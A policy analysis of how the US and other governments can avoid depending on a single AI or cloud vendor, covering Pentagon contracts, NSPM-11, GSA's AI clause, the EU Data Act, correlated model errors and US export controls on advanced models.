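The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022), in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*, put its value at $9 billion, which is a ceiling for all four companies together. Each company was guaranteed only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*.

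MeriTalk (2025) reported that the Pentagon had placed orders worth $2.7 billion by 2025, but the official who gave the figure did not break it down by company. Sweetspot's *JWCC*, an undated tally by a firm that sells contract data, gives a breakdown by company of the money the Pentagon had formally committed. That total is smaller because an agency commits money to an order in stages.

| Company | Money committed | Share | Orders |
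|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $390.2 million | 52% | 77 |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 32% | 79 |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 13% | 20 |
| Google | $21.6 million | 3% | 14 |

Amazon and Microsoft together had 84 percent of the money. Such a split could come from fair competition, since they are also the largest cloud companies outside government. But some of Amazon's biggest orders attracted no rival. Records compiled by HigherGov, another contract database, and by OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment* (2026) include these:

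| Order to Amazon | Value | Bids |
|---|---|---|
| Army cloud services, November 2024 | $158 million when announced | 1 |
| Air Force data center cloud, May 2025 | Up to $29 million | 4 |
| Advana, a Pentagon data platform, September 2025 | Up to $846 million | 1 |
| Missile Defense Agency cloud, 2026 | $398 million | 1 |

Four orders are too few to show how often this happens, but all four companies did compete for one of them, by far the smallest. In January 2026 the Air Force gave Amazon a further $581.3 million, without competition, for its Cloud One program, according to Washington Technology's *AWS lands $581M sole source deal under Air Force Cloud One program* (2026). Google, Oracle and Microsoft are also Cloud One providers. NAVSEA's order to Microsoft suggests that rivals may stay away because they might be unable to take over a system built on another company's cloud.

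The Department of the Navy announced another approach, in which its cloud office gave orders to all four companies so that offices can get cloud services through one place. This makes it quicker to start a new project with a different vendor, which is an improvement over JEDI, but it does much less for a system that already runs on one company's cloud.

### What a second source costs

Weapons buyers have argued for decades about whether a second supplier is worth paying for. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney made all the engines for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engines tended to stall and wore out quickly, and the Air Force thought the company was slow to fix them. It paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and in 1984 it gave General Electric about three-quarters of the next year's order. After that, the two companies competed for shares of the orders.

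The Air Force estimated the saving in the first four years at about 21 percent of the engines' lifetime cost, a figure GAO later cited. Any such estimate depends on what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival, which nobody could observe. The Air Force also gained some protection against design faults, because a problem in one company's engine would no longer ground every aircraft.

The same argument arose again over the F-35 fighter's engine. GAO calculated in 2007 that keeping a second engine would cost an extra $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that competition would have to save 10.3 to 12.3 percent to recover the money. GAO thought it was reasonable to expect such savings, based on past engine competitions. The Pentagon's leaders thought the second engine was a waste of money and canceled it in 2011.

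Economists who doubt the value of a second supplier argue that splitting an order gives each supplier less production experience. If each doubling of output cuts the cost of an engine by 10 percent, two makers that split an order equally will each have costs per engine about 11 percent higher than a single maker would. Competition then has to cut prices by about 10 percent before the buyer gains anything. A guaranteed share can also weaken competition, because a company that is sure of 40 percent of the order has little reason to bid low for that part.

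The Pentagon's cloud contract has the opposite weakness. Its $100,000 guarantee is too small to make any vendor less eager to compete, but it gives a losing vendor no work through which to learn the Pentagon's systems.

With AI, the main cost of a second source is security approval, connections and testing, and much of that cost is the same however heavily the agency uses the model. If preparing a second model costs $1.5 million and keeping it tested costs $500,000 a year, the total over three years is $3 million. That is 10 percent of the three-year bill for an agency spending $10 million a year on its main model, but equal to the whole bill for one spending $1 million a year. Price competition might save the larger agency enough to cover the cost. The smaller one would have to justify the second model as insurance or share the cost with other agencies.

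### Eight companies, fewer models

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. It said in the release that it would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock." About a week later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the military would "never again" rely on a single model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*.

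Michael divided the companies into makers of proprietary models, open-source providers, and infrastructure companies "like Microsoft and AWS," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), but he did not sort all eight. The proprietary model makers are clearly OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI business xAI makes Grok. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, develops open models. Nvidia mainly sells chips but also publishes open models, and Oracle mainly sells cloud services. So four companies mainly contribute models, or five if Nvidia counts.

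The open models could be important despite being few, because a developer cannot cut off the Pentagon's access to a model if the Pentagon holds its own copy.

At the time of the announcement, some of the eight companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying. DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish whether all the companies had full authorization for classified networks. By September, users of Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, had tried both ChatGPT and Grok, according to Michael, so at least two of the models had reached classified work.

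Unclassified work followed a similar pattern. The Pentagon had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI from July 2025, but GenAI.mil, the military's main AI website, opened that December with Gemini. More than 1.3 million people used the site in its first five months. ChatGPT and Grok joined only on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), more than 13 months after OpenAI and xAI got their contracts.

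Some accounts say earlier Pentagon guidance called for at least two AI labs cleared for classified work, but no public document appears to confirm this. If the guidance existed, it had little effect, since in February 2026 Claude was still the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks.

### What NSPM-11 requires

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, and blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors." Four of its provisions matter most here.

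- **Several vendors.** Within 120 days, agencies must update their procurement processes to ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors."
- **No off switch.** Through contract clauses or other means, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. Nor may a company materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval.
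- **Termination.** As far as the law allows, agencies must stop doing business with any company that has repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent" with the memorandum's policy. This includes work that such companies do as subcontractors.
- **No enforceable rights.** The memorandum creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity."

The rule against an off switch supports the aim of having several vendors in one respect, because a back-up supplier is of little use in a war if it can also withdraw. The administration argues that a company that reserves the power to withdraw, or might use it, is not a dependable supplier.

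But the termination rule can reduce the number of suppliers. Few companies make the most advanced models, and the Pentagon has already excluded one of them, Anthropic. If another refused the government's terms, the Pentagon would have to drop it too, even where its model ran inside an integrator's system. Michael said in March that he wanted to give every lab the same terms because "I need redundancy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Uniform terms make it easier to move work between vendors, but a dispute over one clause could exclude several vendors at once.

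The memorandum's goal in using several vendors is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, but each ban on a leading company widens it.

An agency head can waive the termination rule for up to a year when national security requires it, and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The waiver avoids a sudden loss of service, but an agency is most likely to need one for a model it cannot replace. The threat of termination is therefore weakest against the vendors the agency depends on most. The memorandum doesn't require the agency to prepare a replacement during the waiver.

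The last provision means that nobody outside government can enforce the requirement to use several vendors. If an intelligence agency kept using one company's model, a rival could not sue under the memorandum. It would have to bring an ordinary procurement case, and Oracle's case shows that this can achieve little even when the agency has misapplied a statute. A later president could also withdraw the memorandum, as happened to its predecessor.

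Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, sees the memorandum as a response to the government's dependence on single suppliers. She told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that the administration clearly wants to be able to remove contractors more easily, and that she was waiting to see what this would look like in a contract clause. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, said the memorandum guides negotiators, but the result "depends on the contract you write."

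### What happened by the October deadline

The 120 days ran out on October 3. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not appear to have published an updated procurement process by then or in the following weeks. They may have finished the work without announcing it, since much of their buying is secret and the memorandum has a classified annex.

On October 20, the Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI, with templates to help officials apply the administration's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles to the language models they buy (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials can adapt the templates' wording for solicitations and contracts, and the accompanying memo says that complying with the White House's directives is mandatory. Nothing comparable, such as a standard form for naming a second model, is public for the requirement to use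 several vendors.

Still, by early September the Pentagon had three companies' models on GenAI.mil and, by Michael's account, had moved most of its classified work away from Anthropic. These changes began before the memorandum and were due more to the dispute with Anthropic, so they are weak evidence that the new rule had any effect.

### Contracts, products and working alternatives

A "several vendors" rule could require an agency to hold several contracts, use several products, or have a working alternative for each critical task. In February 2026 the Pentagon had four contracts and was using at least two products, Gemini on GenAI.mil and Claude on classified networks, but it had no working alternative to Claude.

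A government that uses several AI vendors can still depend on a single one for each job. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told Nextgov/FCW, in an interview that Defense One carried, that the military will probably use different models for writing code, analyzing data, managing supplies and targeting. He said officials want to replace Anthropic "with four model providers." If each of the four did a different job, losing one would leave the Pentagon with no replacement ready for that job. It would still be better off than before, because a single failure would stop only part of its work.

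| Rule or arrangement | What it demands | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| FAR preference for several suppliers | Several contracts, unless officials justify using one | The agency itself, or a court if a harmed company sues |
| The four-vendor cloud contract | A fair chance for each vendor at each order, with exceptions | Mainly the vendors, by protesting |
| The eight-company agreements | Access to several companies' products on classified networks | The Pentagon |
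| NSPM-11 | A process that can bring in several companies' models quickly | The agencies, which must review their policies every year |

None of these requires a working alternative. NSPM-11 comes closest, because a process for bringing in models quickly would shorten the wait for a replacement if a vendor failed. It also directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to begin sharing models for common tasks, which could spread the cost of a second model across several agencies. But an agency could comply with all of this and still rely on one model for its most important task.

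A rule requiring a working alternative would be harder to write. Someone would have to decide which tasks are critical, and agencies would have a reason to keep the list short, because every entry would cost money. The rule would also have to set a deadline for moving the work to the alternative. Otherwise, a model could count as ready once it had passed its security review, even if nobody had used it for the task.

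Checking for a working alternative would also be harder. An auditor can count contracts from a database, and can often find out which products an agency uses by asking. But the only convincing check is to move the task to the second model for a day or a week, and measure how long the move takes and how much worse the results are. For classified work, the inspector would need a clearance and the cooperation of a busy unit.

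Outside pressure for checks is growing, but mostly on the companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the defense secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. OpenAI or Google could report a lot about its own model but might not know whether the Pentagon had a tested substitute for it. The Pentagon's Inspector General is better placed to find out and is already auditing sole-source cloud awards. But that audit covers how the Pentagon chose its vendors, and a separate audit would have to test whether the Pentagon could leave them.

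## What contract terms and in-house skills make switching possible?

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract with an AI vendor, while several companies still want the work. At that stage it can negotiate what it will take with it if it leaves, how long the vendor must help with the switch, and what leaving will cost. The agency also needs staff who know how to use those rights.

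### Terms that lower the cost of leaving

Suppose a pensions agency uses an AI assistant that draws on its manuals to answer staff questions. The vendor has fine-tuned the model on 5,000 sample answers that the agency's experts wrote, and the system has logged a million questions and replies.

A right to export data should let the agency take all of this out in a format that other software can read. The right is much less useful if it covers only what the vendor's system has made from the data. Many assistants search documents using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. One company's embeddings generally don't work with another company's model, so the agency needs the original passages, and any labels its staff added, to rebuild the search. It also needs to check the export before the contract ends, because the vendor may have to delete its copy afterwards.

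Owning the fine-tuned model is of limited use to an agency because it is an adjusted version of the vendor's own model, which the agency usually cannot run anywhere else. The 5,000 sample answers are more useful, because the agency can use them to train a rival's model. The agency should also have rights to the prompts, including any that an integrator wrote, and to the logs, which it can use to test a replacement on the questions staff actually ask. AI companies' standard terms often forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing one, so the contract should allow the agency to use its logs to test and train the next model. Even then, privacy rules may require the agency to delete some logs before it needs them.

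An open interface is a published, widely used way for software to send requests to a model. It lets programmers change models without rewriting the application, but it helps less once the agency adopts the vendor's extra features, such as agent tools or built-in memory. The Pentagon had this problem with Maven, where users had built workflows with Claude Code.

An exit assistance clause requires the old vendor to keep the service running for a fixed period, hand over documents and answer the new vendor's questions. The agency can agree the price of this help at the start and hold back part of the final payment until the new system works. However, a bankrupt vendor cannot help, and a banned one may not be allowed to.

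A contract that sets prices beyond its first term protects an agency from a cheap offer that later becomes expensive, but only until the vendor retires the model. It could also cap the price of the successor, though the two sides might then disagree about which new model is the successor.

Rehearsing a switch to another vendor shows whether the other contract terms work. The agency exports its data, connects a second model, runs a sample of real work, and records how long this took and how many answers got worse. A contract can require the vendor to cooperate with a rehearsal every year. The results go out of date when either vendor replaces its model, and an agency short of money will be tempted to rehearse only its easiest task.

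### What the White House memos require

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has issued two memos on these terms. The Biden administration released the first, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), in September 2024, but for most contracts it applied only to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025. Eleven days after that date, the Trump administration replaced it with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), so the first memo had almost no time to affect ordinary purchases.

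Both memos aim to stop agencies from depending on a single vendor, and much of their wording is the same. The older memo is more specific.

| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on knowledge | The vendor trains agency staff and documents what a new vendor would need | The contract covers "knowledge transfers," without details |
| Moving data and models | Required where relevant and practicable | Required where applicable |
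| Work made under the contract | Broad rights to code, data and models | Rights to code and models, with separate rules on data |
| Prices | Transparent for the system's whole life, with no charge for taking data out | Transparent |
| Telling other agencies the price | The vendor may not forbid it, with narrow exceptions | No equivalent term |
| Reporting | Agencies report progress on part of the memo to OMB | No report to OMB |

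M-25-22 dropped two useful pricing terms. Cloud companies often charge "egress fees" when a customer moves its data elsewhere, which makes switching more expensive. If agencies can compare prices, a vendor will find it harder to charge a locked-in agency more than others pay.

M-25-22 goes further in one respect by requiring contracts to let the agency test the system regularly. Any independent evaluation must use data that the agency has defined, and the vendor should not have access to that data. An agency that builds such a test for its current model can also use it on a rival's to prepare for a switch, but neither memo requires this.

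The protections also come late in the process. Under M-25-22, an agency should start working with the vendor on data transfers as soon as it decides not to extend the contract. If the agency loses its vendor suddenly, it never makes that decision, so this step isn't triggered.

M-25-22 exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. NSPM-11 addresses some of these exempt uses, but through a general rule about using several vendors. M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests corrections, though it probably covers a word processor that an agency uses mainly for its AI features. As vendors add AI to office software, many of the tools staff use most could fall outside the memo.

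### Have agencies complied?

Since September 30, 2025, M-25-22 has applied to new solicitations and to options that agencies exercise on older contracts. Agencies had until late December 2025 to update their purchasing procedures. There appears to be no public count of AI contracts that contain the required terms. The memo told GSA to build a shared library of contract language and negotiated prices, but only executive branch agencies can see it.

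GAO's study of 13 AI purchases does not settle the question either, because agencies signed all those contracts before the memo existed. But FEMA's trouble with its disaster-planning tool shows what can happen without such terms.

The offers that gave each agency ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a dollar or less did not fit well with memo M-25-22, which encourages agencies to favor vendors that avoid exclusive discounts and charge everyone the same public prices. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic agreements require no minimum order, as the memo recommends. Even if HHS's order for Claude included terms that make switching easier, the department did not feel able to switch when it announced a sole-source award to Anthropic in October 2026.

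GSA's standard clause for AI contracts is the clearest sign that the memo is being carried out. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), referred to M-25-22 for its definition of American AI.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA published the first draft in March 2026, a second in June, and the final text at the end of September. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that both drafts required vendors to let agencies export data in open, machine-readable formats. The government would own everything it put into the model, the model's answers, and any custom development. Vendors would keep their underlying models, and the June draft added that they need not disclose source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. So the pensions agency could own its fine-tuning work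 but be unable to run the resulting model without its vendor.

The June draft would also require a vendor to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for a minimum period. This would help the agency check its vendor's next model, but it would not give the agency access to a rival's model when switching is cheapest.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
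|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI systems | Language models, unless incidental or part of a common product | Language models the government buys, including in office software where they are a material feature |
| Foreign models | Banned | Vendors must favor models under US control | Vendors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models |
| Suspending a model | For poor performance | Until the vendor fixes its performance | At any time |
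| Vendor's liability for removal costs after a breach | No cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | 25 percent of the order |

The cap could leave an agency paying most of the cost of switching. NAVSEA estimated that leaving Microsoft's cloud would cost $80 million, on an order worth $64.6 million. If a similar cap had applied there, Microsoft would have owed at most about $16 million, and only if the Navy had ended the order because Microsoft broke its terms. Under the cap, an agency gets nothing when a vendor goes bankrupt or when the government drops a vendor for its own reasons.

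Suppliers mostly objected to the duties that the June draft would have passed down to everyone who helped to supply a model. Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of an open model may never deal with the government or see its data, so it could not comply. Palantir objected that the rule would hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no authority to impose it across government. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the protection for vendors' intellectual property but wanted narrower government ownership of data and more time to comply.

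Some of these objections matter for dependence, because agencies will have fewer vendors to choose from if the clause drives companies away. In a letter that Nvidia cited, more than 230 companies also argued that open-weight models help customers avoid being locked in to one provider, because customers can run them on their own computers. The argument is sound, although many of the signatories have an interest in making it because they sell or publish open models.

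GSA accepted part of the argument. Among subcontractors, only those that handle government data have duties under the final clause (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the exemption from the rules on foreign control covers only models whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Few leading open models meet that standard, so an agency may find it harder to buy a foreign open-weight model as a back-up through a GSA contract.

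GSA also removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles," which had worried both companies and civil liberties groups, but kept the right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that the final version offers "less opportunity for political weaponization." An official could still use that right to press a vendor over its model's answers.

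The rules on exporting data probably remain in the final clause, since Will's account of the final changes doesn't mention any to those rules. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its catalog contracts on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but don't have to. GSA still has to complete formal rulemaking to make the clause permanent.

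The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. This matters because agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the FAR, which covers commercial products and, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains, doesn't require a vendor to give the government more rights than it gives other customers. If a single agency asks for its own logs and prompts and a year of exit assistance, the vendor can refuse. GSA has a stronger position because it negotiates for the whole government, though a vendor can still choose not to sell through GSA.

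### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act requires providers of cloud and similar services to offer some exit terms, so customers, including public authorities, do not have to negotiate for them. These switching rules have applied since September 12, 2025.

The contract may not require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the transfer, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer can extend the transfer period once. After the transfer period, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. A normal switch should therefore take about three months from the day the customer gives notice, and a difficult one up to nine months unless the customer asks for longer.

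Providers may currently charge customers for switching, but no more than the switch costs them. From January 12, 2027, they may not charge for switching at all, including for moving data out. The ban does not cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Providers may also still pass on the cost of moving data between two providers that a customer uses at once, so an authority that keeps a working alternative may continue to pay for those transfers.

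The Act covers services that give customers on-demand network access to shared, adjustable computing resources, including cloud software. It does not name AI services, but a language model that an agency rents over the internet seems to fit. A vendor could still argue that it sells answers, not computing resources. If the Act applies, the agency could take its prompts and logs, but probably not its fine-tuned model, because the right to export excludes the vendor's trade secrets and intellectual property.

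Providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, must help customers reach a comparable level of service with the new provider. Software providers only have to offer open interfaces and export data in a common format. The ban on switching charges does not apply to services built mostly for one customer, which are often the hardest to leave.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act as part of its "Digital Omnibus," a package meant to simplify EU digital law. As drafted, the changes would relax the switching duties for customized services under contracts signed by September 12, 2025, and for smaller providers. Companies would be spared from renegotiating old contracts, but the authorities with the oldest and most customized systems would lose some of the Act's help with switching.

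### Who will use these rights?

Some critics think better contracts will achieve little because governments lack people who understand what they are buying. In *From Customer to Hostage*, Mullins (2026) argues that the US government buys technology as if it were pencils and office furniture, regards its own role as unimportant, and so depends on vendors for both the technology and the ability to use it.

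Mullins's main example is a logistics system for which the Air Force turned to Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation for new software in 2004. It canceled the program eight years later, after spending about $1 billion. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon, found that the deepest cause of the failure was that people "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying." Mullins also cites a 2007 McKinsey study in which the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outsourced IT than others.

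This evidence only partly supports Mullins. The institute also thought it possible that nobody in the world knew how long the Air Force system would take or what it would cost. If so, more expert staff might have advised against the project but could not have rescued it. For the banks, keeping work in-house may also be a result of good management rather than its cause, since well-managed banks can do it more easily.

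Still, someone has to carry out every exit term. An agency without engineers cannot tell whether an exported file is complete or write a fair test for a rival's model. The security approvals that slowed the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic also depend on government staff. Dudley reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, made an early target of the small federal office that oversees the security of cloud services.

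Switching vendors is harder for smaller governments. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed more than 600 state AI contracts and found a median value of about $1 million. If such a contract ran for three years, one in-house specialist at $200,000 a year would cost 60 percent of the contract's value. Purchasing rules that predate AI add to the difficulty. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and found that long-standing purchasing practices shape which AI a city buys and who controls it.

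Governments have strong reasons not to build their own AI systems. Almost no agency could justify the cost of training a leading model, and government salaries cannot match those at AI companies. Running an open model is more realistic, but M-24-18 warned that an agency that hosts its own model bears the full cost of computing power and energy, which a commercial developer spreads over many customers. US law also gives preference to commercial products, partly because governments have a poor record with custom ones. A custom system that only a few employees understand can be as hard to replace as a vendor's, especially if some of them leave.

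Agencies need much less expertise to switch models than to build one. A small team that can export data, write tests and connect a second model would be enough for many agencies, and several agencies could share one.

### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft

The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein is a strong recent example of a government planning a move away from Microsoft software. In April 2024 its cabinet decided to move about 30,000 government computers from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free, open-source alternative. By October 2025 the state had also moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million emails and calendar entries, from Microsoft's email system to open-source software.

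In December 2025 the state's digital ministry reported that almost 80 percent of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. It expected to save more than €15 million in license fees in 2026, against a one-time cost of €9 million that year. At that rate, the state would recover the year's investment in about seven months. The ministry runs the project, and its estimate probably leaves out much of the time staff spent learning the new programs.

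Staff, including people in the courts, complained about email problems during the switch, and opposition politicians questioned whether employees whose computers had changed could work properly. The remaining 20 percent of workplaces still needed Microsoft because some specialized government software works only with Word or Excel. As with the Pentagon's move off Claude, the last systems were probably the most closely tied to the old product.

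Schleswig-Holstein had some advantages in moving away from Microsoft that most agencies lack. Its political leaders committed to the change for several years, and a public IT company it owns jointly with other German governments could run much of the new system. Neither advantage depended on an exit clause in a Microsoft contract.

After a Microsoft outage in November 2026, the former White House technology official Christopher Steven Marcum made the same argument for open software in the United States. In FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026), he argues that the outage showed how vulnerable lock-in makes the government. An agency with the right to use the code could hire someone else to run it. Open software would not prevent outages, though, since someone still has to run the servers, as Schleswig-Holstein's email problems showed.

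### Several models in one place

Governments can also make switching easier by giving staff one website with several companies' models. GSA opened USAi to federal agencies in August 2025, with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It grew out of a chatbot that GSA had built for its own employees. After President Trump's order in February 2026, GSA removed Anthropic's models, and users could switch to the others without learning a new website.

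GSA runs the platform itself, so an agency can change models there without becoming more dependent on a company like Palantir. GSA can also test models once for many agencies, which helps those that could not afford their own testing team. Its staff need to build and maintain a website and a set of tests, which is far easier than building a language model.

USAi works best for tasks that a person can do in a chat window, such as summarizing a report. It would help the pensions agency much less, because the agency's assistant depends on the manuals, the fine-tuning and the software around them. The agency could use USAi to find out which rival model answers its staff's questions best, but it would then have to rebuild the assistant on that model.

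## Does having several vendors make government AI safer?

A government that adds a second AI vendor hopes to keep its services running, get better terms, be able to drop an unsafe model, and avoid giving one company too much power. Users of GSA's USAi website could switch models after the February ban because the ban affected only one vendor. A second vendor helps much less when the same event disrupts both, or when both models give the same wrong answer.

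### Shared platforms

Models from several companies run inside Palantir's Maven platform, so a failure at Palantir could cut military users off from all of them. Suppose a platform like this is down 1 percent of the time, and each model is also down 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. With one model, the service is unavailable for about 7.3 days a year. A second model reduces this to about 3.7 days, but a third removes less than another hour, because almost all the remaining failures come from the platform. Adding a second platform would then reduce downtime far more than adding a third model.

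The same reasoning applies to two models running on one company's cloud. A chip shortage is a slower-moving risk. Many AI companies rely on Nvidia, but chips already in a data center keep working, so a shortage would mostly limit the companies' growth.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Agencies might also want a second model to catch the first one's errors, which works only if the two make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do, using three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and the second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark. For the third, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

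When two models both got a multiple-choice question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, on average across pairs of models, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually offered more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Suppose an agency has two vendors' models sort benefit claims into four categories, and a person reviews every claim on which they disagree. The reviewer will see every claim that only one model gets wrong. But if both models get the same 500 claims wrong and behave like the models on Helm, they will agree on the wrong category for about 300 of them, and nobody will review those. If they chose among the wrong categories at random, they would agree on about 167. The study does not measure how often two models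 fail on the same question, so an agency would have to measure that on its own claims.

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. On Helm, when both models were wrong, two from the same company gave the same answer about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. By the paper's estimates, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 74 percent if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Governments usually want leading models, whose mistakes are the most alike.

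Two other studies from 2025, which Kim and colleagues discuss, had similar findings. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do. In one extreme case on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published link between the two. A government with contracts for both would, in effect, have got the same mistakes from each.

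Using one vendor's model to grade another's has a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. An agency is therefore better off monitoring one vendor's model with another's than using a single vendor for both, but it still needs people to check a sample of the answers.

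In a simulation using the résumé data, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if each employer had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so agreement between models is not always a fault. But someone wrongly denied a benefit by one model would have a worse chance on appeal if a similar model from another vendor handled it.

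The leaderboard models are older than those governments buy now, and exam questions differ from office work. The study also does not cover outages or hacking. Similar models may even help keep a service running, since staff and software can move more easily to a replacement that behaves like the old model. But the more alike two models are, the worse they are at checking each other's work.

### Can several American vendors protect a foreign government?

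Vendors based in the same country are also subject to the same government. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a US company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would have let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The order applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

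On June 26, the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

A foreign ministry that kept OpenAI's newest model as its back-up would not have been much better off. DW reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so two American vendors restricted their best models in the same month at the US government's request. Buying from both companies gives an American agency some protection, because it can lobby its own government or qualify as a trusted partner. A foreign agency is less likely to be able to do either.

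The damage was probably small because the restrictions covered only the newest models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 just days before the order, and few ministries could have built important services on it by then. Agencies using older Claude models could keep using them. The risk would be much greater if Washington restricted the models that foreign governments use every day.

Europeans disagree about how to interpret the order. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as a "kill switch" and warns that hosting American services on French soil would not prevent another one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the opposite view, pointing out that the models were unavailable inside the United States too and arguing that the order reached foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool at hand. If that is right, the United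 States was not trying to cut Europe off, but a ministry that lost a model it needed would still have the same problem.

Foreign customers also had little warning and no obvious procedure to follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the US government did not publish the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had advised for years that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

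A foreign government could add a vendor outside American control, but it has few options. Even Mistral's models lagged behind their American rivals, according to Fortune (2026). A weaker model may still be good enough as a back-up for a few weeks. The French council wants public buyers to favor European suppliers and wants rules that make it easier to switch between services.

Alternatively, a government can run its own copy of an open model, which nobody can switch off from abroad. The drawback is that a dangerous open model is harder to take out of use everywhere. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers on the day it received the order. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in an open model, each government with a copy would have to learn about the flaw, judge how serious it was, and decide for itself to stop using the model.

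### Should it be easy to replace a vendor that refuses?

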